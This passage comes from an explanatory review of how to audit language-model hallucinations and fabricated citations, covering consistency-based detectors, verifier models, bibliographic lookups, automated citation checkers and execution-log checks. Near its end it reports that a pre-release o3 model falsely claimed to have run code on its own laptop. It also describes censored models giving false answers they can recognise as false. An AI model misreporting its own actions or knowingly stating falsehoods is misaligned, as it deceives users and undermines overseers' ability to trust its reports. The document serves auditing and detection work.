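Tan and colleagues don't establish the causes, but suggest that misconceptions in the training data may be one. If thousands of web pages attribute a statistic to a report that doesn't contain it, a model learns the false attribution as easily as a true one. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about widespread misconceptions, stayed the same when the prompt changed.

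A strong association can have the same effect, even if every statement in the training data is true. To show this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated profiles of 20,000 fictitious people with attributes such as birth city, university and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$. Otherwise, the program picked the attribute at random from $K$ possible values. The value linked to the surname is therefore correct with probability

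$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

At $\rho$ = 0.9, a model that relies on the surname is right more than nine times in ten. It answers just as confidently about people whose surnames mislead it and about people it has never encountered.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on these profiles and tried to detect the models' hallucinations from word probabilities and internal states. Some detectors worked well at $\rho$ = 0, but most failed at 0.9. They also trained models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The models gave this reply less often as the association grew stronger, and models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

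They then put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5 and three other current models, ten times each. To estimate how strongly a question was associated with the model's usual answer, they counted how often people, places and things from the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those from the answer. The greater this overlap, the more often the ten answers agreed. On the two smaller models, most detectors were barely better than chance for the questions with the most overlap. The Wikipedia overlap is only a proxy, since outsiders can't measure associations in a commercial model's training data.

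For references, such associations most likely come from famous work. The references that Naser could confirm had median citation counts from 359 to 1,133, depending on the model. If models mostly recall heavily cited papers, then a model that invents a title will probably attribute it to someone who wrote one of those papers.

Developers can also train a falsehood into a model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models from Chinese developers that often give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so the false answers don't come from a lack of knowledge alone.

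### How detectors do on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, then collected 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any differed in meaning.

This definition is strict, because a model that gives one wrong answer 90% of the time has only about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of giving it 15 times in a row. An auditor who collects five answers would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing that wrong answer every time. Some errors that Tan and colleagues class as inconsistent would therefore pass an ordinary audit. However, an audit at temperature 1 would produce more variation than one at their setting of 0.5.

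They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer errors, but repeated questioning would miss a greater share of them. The comparison covers open models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether the pattern continues in today's largest models.

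Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For each model and question set, they mixed correct answers with self-consistent errors, and separately with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
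| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy, from ten answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same classifier with a second model added | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Among detectors that need no training, semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, was the best at detecting inconsistent errors but the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors was below 0.5 in six of the eight tests and only 0.54 in the best one. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank false answers as less suspect than true ones. This can happen because self-consistent errors by definition never vary, whereas a model sometimes gives a correct answer and then a different one.

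Part of the fall in semantic entropy therefore comes from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. But the definition doesn't involve word probabilities or internal states, and the detectors that use those also did worse. Self-consistent errors seem to resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its text.

### Adding a second model's internal states

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a classifier on the verifier's internal states while it read them. They combined this classifier's score, $s_V$, with the score from the original model's internal states, $s_M$:

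$$s = (1-\lambda)s_M + \lambda s_V$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues chose the value that worked best on a separate set of answers.

Adding the verifier improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. When the classifiers were trained on one question set and tested on the other, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. When training and test questions came from the same set, it rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

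A large verifier from another developer worked best. On answers from Qwen2.5 7B to the science questions, the model's own internal states gave an AUROC of 0.825. Llama 3.1 70B's states gave 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the original model's. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the original model's states added nothing. Even a Llama model with 3 billion weights, which scored 0.813 alone, raised the combined score to 0.845.

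The verifier needs only the question and the answer, so an auditor could use an open model to check a commercial model whose internal states are hidden. The auditor would still need answers already marked right or wrong to train the classifier. The experiments used science and trivia questions, so the gains may not carry over to invented references.

### Changing the prompt

A model can give the same answer whenever the auditor repeats a question word for word, but a different answer when the prompt changes. Ganesh and colleagues measured this in 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options. For TruthfulQA, they shuffled the worked examples before the question, and for another set they used a program to paraphrase the text.

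They call the resulting disagreement prompt multiplicity. Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers. The table shows the largest model they tested from each of six families.

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ambiguity | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
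| Pythia 12B | 20.3% | 19.6% | 28.2% | 50.1% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 28.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| OPT 30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |

On Med-HALT, five of the six models changed their answers to at least half of the questions. Their overall accuracy hardly moved, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both answered about 35% of the medical questions correctly, but the Llama 2 model changed its answers about twice as often.

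Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again with the options shuffled would expose the first model's error but make the second model look reliable.

To find out what hallucination detectors respond to, the researchers tested four of them on three of the question sets. They classed an answer as consistent if two random versions of the prompt led to the same option at least 80% of the time. For each model, they compared each detector's average score on correct and incorrect answers, and then on consistent and inconsistent ones.

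The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and question set, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure consistency instead of correctness. That conclusion is a little too strong, because six significant differences are more than chance would produce, and a significance test doesn't measure the size of a difference. They also tested mostly simple detectors on older models. Still, the result fits what Tan and colleagues found with more accurate detectors.

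An auditor can apply the same idea by rewording the question in each fresh session. This will expose some answers that depend on the wording, but not a misconception that the model repeats under every wording. Leaving web search on can cause further disagreements. When Ganesh and colleagues let models use Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but small changes in wording retrieved different articles and led to different answers.

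### How many fabrications vary

Comparing answers is still worthwhile if enough fabrications change from one answer to the next. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, estimated how many do. They asked four models each factual question three times and kept the questions that a model got wrong every time. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the answers matched, and as varying if all three differed.

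| Model | TriviaQA: varying | HotpotQA: varying | PopQA: varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 38% | 35% |
| LLaDA 8B | 23% | 30% | 35% |
| Dream 7B | 70% | 72% | 84% |

Qwen and Llama write one word after another, as the well-known chatbots do. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and fill in its words over many steps. About a quarter to two-fifths of Qwen's and Llama's errors varied.

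An auditor might catch more than that, because Darshan and colleagues counted an error as repeated even when the third answer differed from the other two, and an auditor could flag that difference. They also left out questions that a model answered correctly once and wrongly twice. But they compared answers by shared words, so some errors may have counted as varying only because the model phrased them differently.

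Disagreement between the three answers separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues point out that this gap is largely circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the same two groups of errors but measured how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 tests.

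They also looked at single answers from the two diffusion models, using each model's confidence as it filled in the words. This method detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, so these errors were harder to find but still partly detectable.

Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both gave wrong answers to the same 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them, and Dream repeated an error on only 67 of those 248. This is another reason to ask a second model, although Dream varied its answers more in general.

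These were all factual questions, so the proportions may differ for invented references. But even if the model describes only a quarter of fabricated sources inconsistently, comparing its answers is worth the effort.

### False answers that the model can recognise

A model may repeat a falsehood because it learned it as a fact, or it may repeat an answer that it would classify as false if asked differently. The experiments on censored models show how to tell these cases apart.

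Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on 12 sensitive subjects and put them to two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights. To establish the facts, they collected answers from the uncensored model GPT-4.1 mini and had another model verify them. When they asked the smaller Qwen model each question ten times, it contradicted 44% of the facts more often than it stated them correctly. An auditor who took the majority answer would therefore have accepted the false version of those facts.

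The researchers then tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. In one version, they showed a model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they asked the model in the same conversation whether its last response contained any inaccurate or biased statements. As an upper bound, they had GPT-4.1 mini judge the same answers.

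| Test | 32B: false answers flagged | 32B: true answers flagged | 8B: false answers flagged | 8B: true answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model judges the answer | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model judges it as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model is asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of true answers passed. The 32B model scored 86.3% when it judged its own answers as if another model had written them, close to the uncensored model's 91.8%. The 8B model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for the uncensored model, mainly because it flagged more true answers. When asked to confess, the 32B model scored 75.3% and the 8B model only 34.4%. The 8B model admitted errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

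Other tests confirmed that the models had learned the correct facts. In one, the researchers switched off the usual chat format and had the 8B model continue a text that introduced an "unbiased AI". Over ten attempts, the share of facts that it stated correctly more often than it contradicted rose from 26% to 61%. Instructing the model to be a neutral and accurate encyclopedia had almost no effect.

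This method may work less well for an invented paper, because the model may have learned nothing about it, whereas a censored model has learned facts that conflict with its answer. When Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true, the average AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.66. That score isn't directly comparable with balanced accuracy, but it suggests that models can't recognise many ordinary self-consistent errors as false.

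In the 2023 test on computer-science titles, telling GPT-4 that a language model had generated a reference worked no better than asking the plain question. An auditor can still paste a suspect citation into a new session, say that another system produced it, and ask whether it is accurate. If the model answers no, that is a reason to look the citation up, but it may also answer yes when the citation is invented.

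### Does training for consistency weaken the audit?

Users expect the same question to get the same answer, so developers have good reason to train models to be consistent. That training could also make a model repeat invented details as reliably as facts. If it raised the probability that two author lists match to 0.96 for a real paper and 0.48 for an invented one, a match would be only twice as likely for the real paper, down from about eight times as likely in the earlier calculation.

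There is some evidence that ordinary training already reduces variation. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base version of Qwen3 14B, trained only to predict text, with the version its developers had trained further to follow instructions. The base version gave ten answers with the same meaning on 1.0% of TruthfulQA questions, and the instruction-trained version did so on 28.5%.

In Liu's main test, a model trained on human preferences gave ten equivalent answers to 40% of the questions. Comparing answers to those questions had an AUROC of 0.500 because the answers all agreed. Using the uncertainty in the model's word probabilities instead gave 0.603. Many of the repeated answers may have been correct, so these results don't show that the training made falsehoods in particular more stable.

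*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) compares ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, then answered the new question.

They compared these scores with how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that clinicians had identified. More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

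This relationship appeared only in comparisons between models. A single model did not make significantly more mistakes on the subjects where it was more consistent. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern. For instance, a model that tends to approve whatever it reads would score well on many of the consistency tests and might also overlook medical errors. The study therefore can't show that training a model to be more consistent would cause more mistakes.

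In the SpikeScore experiments, training for consistent conversation barely affected detection on average, but that method measures the model's internal uncertainty. None of these experiments compares the same model's answers about real and invented references before and after consistency training. The training might make a model repeat one false author list, which would weaken the audit, or consistently say that it doesn't know the paper, which would make the audit easier. An auditor can check a particular model by making up some titles, confirming that no such works exist, and counting how often the model gives the same authors for each title in separate sessions.

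## Checking sources against external databases

Searching a library catalogue can expose an invented source that repeated questioning misses because the model describes it the same way every time. The catalogue's contents don't depend on what the model has learned.

Looking up a source involves two checks. An existence check tests whether the source exists and whether the model has described it correctly. A source that passes can still fail the support check, which tests whether it contains what the model attributes to it. Software can do most of an existence check in seconds, but a support check requires reading the source.

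### How to look up a reference

The auditor first splits the reference into its title, authors, year, journal and identifier. This is easy with text copied from a chat window and harder with a PDF. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a checker that extracts references from PDFs. A rule-based parser read 85.6% of author lists correctly, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. A misread name later looks like a wrong author, so the auditor should check any mismatch against the original text.

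The auditor next looks up the reference's identifier. Many publications have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page, and biomedical papers usually also have a number in the PubMed database. The auditor compares the title listed under the identifier with the title in the reference, because the identifier may belong to a different real paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

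If the identifier is missing or leads elsewhere, the auditor searches for the title. Crossref holds the records that publishers supply for their DOIs. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex cover scholarly work more broadly, and PubMed covers biomedicine. A title that one database lacks may be in another, so the auditor should try several and then search the web. CiteTracer starts with the source that takes the least work to check and ends with the most general. It tries a store of references it has already verified, any links in the reference, eight bibliographic sources, and finally a web search. It stops as soon as the evidence supports the reference.

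Small differences in wording make an exact title match too strict. Topaz and colleagues removed differences in capitals and punctuation and then calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{L_1 + L_2}$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two titles, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are their lengths. They treated a score of 0.90 or more as a possible match and read every possible match themselves, because two different papers can have nearly the same title.

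The auditor then compares the authors and the year with the database record. Topaz and colleagues required the cited names to match the start of the real author list in order, by surname and first initial. This rule accepts "Farquhar et al." but rejects the right first author followed by invented co-authors. Because it checks only the first initial, it can miss an error that *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes, in which a model expands an author's initial into a guessed first name. A year that is off by one may come from the preprint.

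Finally, a person looks at the near-matches. CiteTracer has a separate category, "potential", for references that software can't settle. These include references that use a nickname, such as "Kate" for "Katherine", references with page numbers that no public record confirms, and sources such as blog posts and code repositories that bibliographic databases don't list.

### A real title with two invented authors

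Suppose a model cites "S. Farquhar, E. Lindqvist and P. Moreau, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*, 2024" and gives the article's correct DOI. Lindqvist and Moreau are made up for this example.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the reference | A title, three authors, a journal, a year and a DOI |
| Open the DOI | A *Nature* article |
| Compare the titles | Identical |
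| Compare the journal and year | Both match |
| Compare the authors | The article lists Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal, so only the first name matches |
| Send to a person | The person looks for another version with different authors and finds none |
| Record the result | The article exists, but the model has misstated its authors |

If the model had written "with semantic entropy" instead of "using semantic entropy", its 71-character title would have 68 characters matching the article's 72-character title. The similarity would be (2 × 68)/(71 + 72) = 0.95, so the article would still come up as a possible match.

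Published checkers would give this reference different labels. Topaz and colleagues would count it as verifiable but not correct in every field. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) would call it a minor hallucination, its category for real papers with corrupted details. Li and colleagues would call it hallucinated and identify the author list as the error. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) would label it fake. Under the main scoring rule in Naser's audit, its correct title and year would be enough for it to count as real. An auditor should therefore record which details are wrong before giving an overall verdict.

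*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 references, all in published computing education papers, that combined a real title with false authors, venues or years.

### Twenty-six models on biomedical references

Topaz and colleagues measured how often models identify a real paper but describe it wrongly. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without using web search. They collected 24,518 responses and looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

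The researchers found no matching work for 55.4% of the responses and counted these as fabricated. In 30.9%, the title matched a real paper and an identifier led to it, and they called these responses verifiable. In another 12.0%, the title was real but no identifier led to the paper. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%.

The verifiable references usually had the right journal (97.1%) and year (95.8%), but only 51.7% had a correct author list. In most of the others, the model named the first author correctly and invented the rest. Models that found real papers equally often differed greatly in how well they knew the authors:

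| Model | Verifiable references | Of these, author list correct | All responses correct in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a wrong author list for about seven in ten of the real papers it identified, so comparing its author lists between sessions could wrongly flag many real papers as invented. Comparing only first authors would wrongly flag fewer, but would miss more of the invented papers that the model attributes to a well-known researcher.

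A model can also have a low fabrication rate because it declines many requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

The overall rate depends on the mix of models tested, which included some very small ones. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The choice of passages may also have raised the overall rate, because 50 of the 69 had been published with a fabricated reference, and some of them may have had no real paper that fitted. Topaz and colleagues did not test whether the real papers supported the passages.

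### How accurate the automatic checkers are

Several research groups have built software that automates the whole lookup. Khajavi and colleagues tested theirs on physics references, some of which a language model had altered or replaced with invented ones. The software correctly classified 88.9% of the references as accurate, real but with wrong details, or fabricated. The best chatbot they tried scored 5.7 percentage points lower.

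Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on references in which they had changed one field at a time. It correctly identified 99.0% of those with altered authors. When the references came as clean data files, GPT-5.5 identified 88.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 54.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.8%. CiteTracer called 34 of 1,023 correct references (3.3%) hallucinated. When it read the references from PDFs, the rate rose to 6.8%.

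They also ran CiteTracer on 957 references from papers that two conferences had rejected for fabrication. It flagged 929 and labelled the other 28 "potential". The organisers had already identified all 957 as fabricated, so the test gives no false-alarm rate and leaves out any fabrications the organisers missed.

Shi and colleagues used both real and false references from actual papers, as well as a larger set in which they had created the false references themselves. The percentages below follow from their counts:

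| Checker | Artificial errors: false references caught | Artificial errors: real references flagged | Natural errors: false references caught | Natural errors: real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |

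Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial errors resemble natural ones because GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught the same share of both. That comparison leaves out the real references, of which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% in the set with artificial errors and 47% in the set with natural ones. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none in the first set and nearly half in the second. A low false-alarm rate on clean test data may therefore be a poor guide to how a checker will handle references as people write them.

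They also found that chatbots told to search for a reference did not reliably do so, and that the source of their evidence was unclear. An auditor who asks a chatbot to verify a citation should ask for the record it found, then open it.

As with flagged contradictions, how likely a flag is to be correct depends on how common false references are. At the rates CiteAudit's own system achieved on natural errors, 91% of flags would be correct if 350 of 1,000 references were false, but only 16% if 10 were. Topaz and colleagues found a proportion close to the first for recent models working from memory, while the reference list of a published paper is closer to the second.

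Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools that others had built. They used 104 references from three documents, and 33 of the references had problems such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a broken DOI.

| Tool | Problem references missed, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
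| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. It was designed for one family of conference papers, which may explain the result. The test was also small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Still, every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to misread PDFs, gaps in the databases, limits on automated searches and sensitivity to formatting.

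Many flags concern harmless differences. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) includes a RefChecker report on 26 of its own references. The tool found no errors but gave 19 warnings, all for differences between a preprint and the published version or between two forms of a venue's name.

Conferences use these tools to choose which citations people should check. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), GPTZero flagged for manual checking 9,000 of about 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that ICLR and another conference, NeurIPS, passed flagged references to human reviewers.

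### Checking whether the source supports the statement

To check whether a source supports the model's statement, the auditor opens the full text, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the statement. The abstract is often not enough, because details such as sample sizes and exceptions may appear only in the body or the tables. Asking the model for a page number or an exact quotation can save time, but the auditor still has to check either one against the source.

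*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that passes an existence check but fails a support check. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and it cited the SimpleQA paper. But that paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model generates two follow-up questions from the conversation, and every prompt to the model being tested includes an instruction to cite sources. To limit costs, they used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and all 200 on programming.

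For the first three subjects, they sampled up to five claims from each reply. An automated judge searched for evidence up to five times per claim, downloaded web pages and PDFs, and selected the most relevant passages. It then checked whether the cited source existed as described and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for invented software packages and functions, and counted the whole reply as a hallucination if it found even one.

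Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30.2%. Without web search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search averaged 38.2%.

The table shows the two kinds of failure for the research questions:

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Content not supported | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
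| GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Web search eliminated most citations of missing sources, but the models still made many unsupported claims. With web search, checking only whether each source exists would have caught about a quarter of Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims (7.0/29.6) and an eighth of GPT-5.2's (6.4/52.6).

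In the same figures, 22.6% of all claims from Opus 4.5 with web search (29.6% − 7.0%) had a sound reference that did not support them. Since 93.0% of the claims had a sound reference, about 24% of those references (22.6/93.0) did not support the claim. For GPT-5.2, the figure is about 49% (46.2/93.6).

The gap between the two models may come partly from the sources they cited. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers, many of them available mainly as PDFs. The models could not open PDFs directly from the links they retrieved, so they may have described papers they had not read in full.

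The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research replies. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed as described, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support decisions. The published rates of unsupported claims are therefore approximate, and an auditor should expect careful readers to disagree in some cases.

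In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. On programming questions, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, so the 30% figure may not hold for newer models. The biomedical study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but its results don't update HalluHard's because it did not allow web search or check whether the cited sources supported the claims.

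### Web addresses that never existed

Models with web search often cite a web page instead of a paper. If the address doesn't work, the page may have disappeared or the model may have invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to separate the two cases. They classified a dead address as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it held none.

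In a test of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's web addresses didn't work, and between 3.0% and 13.3% had no archived copy either.

| System | Addresses checked | Stale | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research agent | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
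| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

The two deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, together invented addresses more than twice as often as the other eight systems (10.7% against 4.8%). Gemini's agent accounts for the whole difference, since OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%.

None of the dead addresses from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models generated the addresses without retrieving the pages, though each model had only about 18 to 35 dead addresses. A stale address, meaning a dead one with an archived copy, is some evidence that the model found a real page through an outdated search index, but the address could also have come from the model's training data.

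Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses conservative lower bounds, but this is doubtful because the rates also include real pages that the archive never copied. An auditor should treat a dead address without an archived copy as suspect and search for the page's title before calling the address invented.

They also released a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether an address works and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. They let three models use it to replace bad addresses while answering 435 questions. The share of addresses confirmed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

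These results leave out addresses the tool could not classify, which made up 10% to 20% of those the models proposed. When the researchers opened 600 of the unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies throughout, dead addresses would make up another one or two percent of the total. Some models also fail to use the tool properly. GPT-5 nano, a small model, ran the check but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were not live.

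A working address only passes the existence check. The auditor still has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

### Works that databases miss or describe wrongly

Failing to find a title doesn't prove that the work was invented. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex to recover 548 real works from outside biomedicine that a search limited to PubMed could have missed. According to Badalova and Mayr, Zhao and colleagues allowed for such gaps by measuring how often references matched no database record before language models were in wide use, then counting only the increase since then as possible hallucinations. This method works for estimating a total across millions of references, but it can't show whether a particular unmatched reference is real.

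Theses, technical reports, local-history books and older papers in small journals are the most likely to be missing from databases. The auditor can look for these by searching the publisher's or university's site, checking a national library catalogue or writing to the supposed author.

Models may also be more likely to guess about such works. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about research papers with fewer than 50 citations and about papers they had made up. The models declined to answer more often about the made-up papers and hallucinated details more often about the real ones. A little-known real paper can therefore fail both tests, because the model gives different details each time and the main databases have no record of it.

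Database records can be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that the most frequent issue with automated checking was an apparent mismatch between references in the records of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, and the same references as printed in its papers. When a record and a citation disagree, the auditor should check the first page of the work itself. A search result may also be only another paper's reference list, and Li and colleagues warn that search engines can pick up fabricated references after publication. The auditor therefore needs to find the work or its publisher's record of it.

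A paywall can block the support check without blocking the existence check, because publishers' websites often show everyone the title and authors but not the full text. Automated tools may not see even the title, because many sites block them. In the larger of the two tests by Rao and colleagues, sites refused access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of the addresses, depending on the model, and most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. When the researchers opened a sample of refused addresses in a real browser, 99.7% were live. An auditor who can't get the text through a library or from the authors should record the support check as not done, because counting the claim as unsupported would penalise a model for citing a closed journal.

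Public databases don't cover private files such as unpublished drafts, datasets from laboratory instruments and internal reports, as Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) note in *MuninAI*. They built an assistant that searches a research group's own collection and adds a warning to an answer if it cannot verify a cited reference. An auditor without such a system can ask whoever holds the files whether a cited document exists and what it contains. If the model claims to have opened the file or calculated something from it, the auditor also needs the execution log.

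## Checking claims about data and methods against records of the work

Suppose a model says, "I ran the regression on the 2022 survey and the coefficient was 0.31." An auditor can use a bibliographic database to confirm that the survey exists, but to check whether the model ran the regression, the auditor has to look for records the work would have left behind.

| Record | What the auditor looks for | What it leaves open |
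|---|---|---|
| Execution log | A tool call that ran a regression before the model reported the coefficient | Whether the script did what the model described |
| Data file | The 2022 wave, with the number of rows the model gave | Whether the regression used this file |
| Code | A regression with the variables and exclusions the model described | Whether this version of the code ever ran |
| Rerun | The same coefficient from the same code and file | Whether the code follows the method the model claimed |

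Suppose the model says that it got 0.31 from the 2022 data, and the log shows that a script named "regression_2022" ran and printed 0.31. The auditor opens the script and finds that it loads the 2021 file. Rerunning the script gives 0.31 again, so the number is reproducible, but the model's statement about where it came from is false. An auditor who had only read the log and rerun the script would have accepted the claim.

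Before looking at these records, the auditor should find out which tools the model had. If the model could not run code, any claim that it ran a regression is false.

### A model that claimed to use a laptop

In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 is a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and the version they tested had no tool for running code. Human testers and AI agents held more than 1,000 conversations with it. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer.

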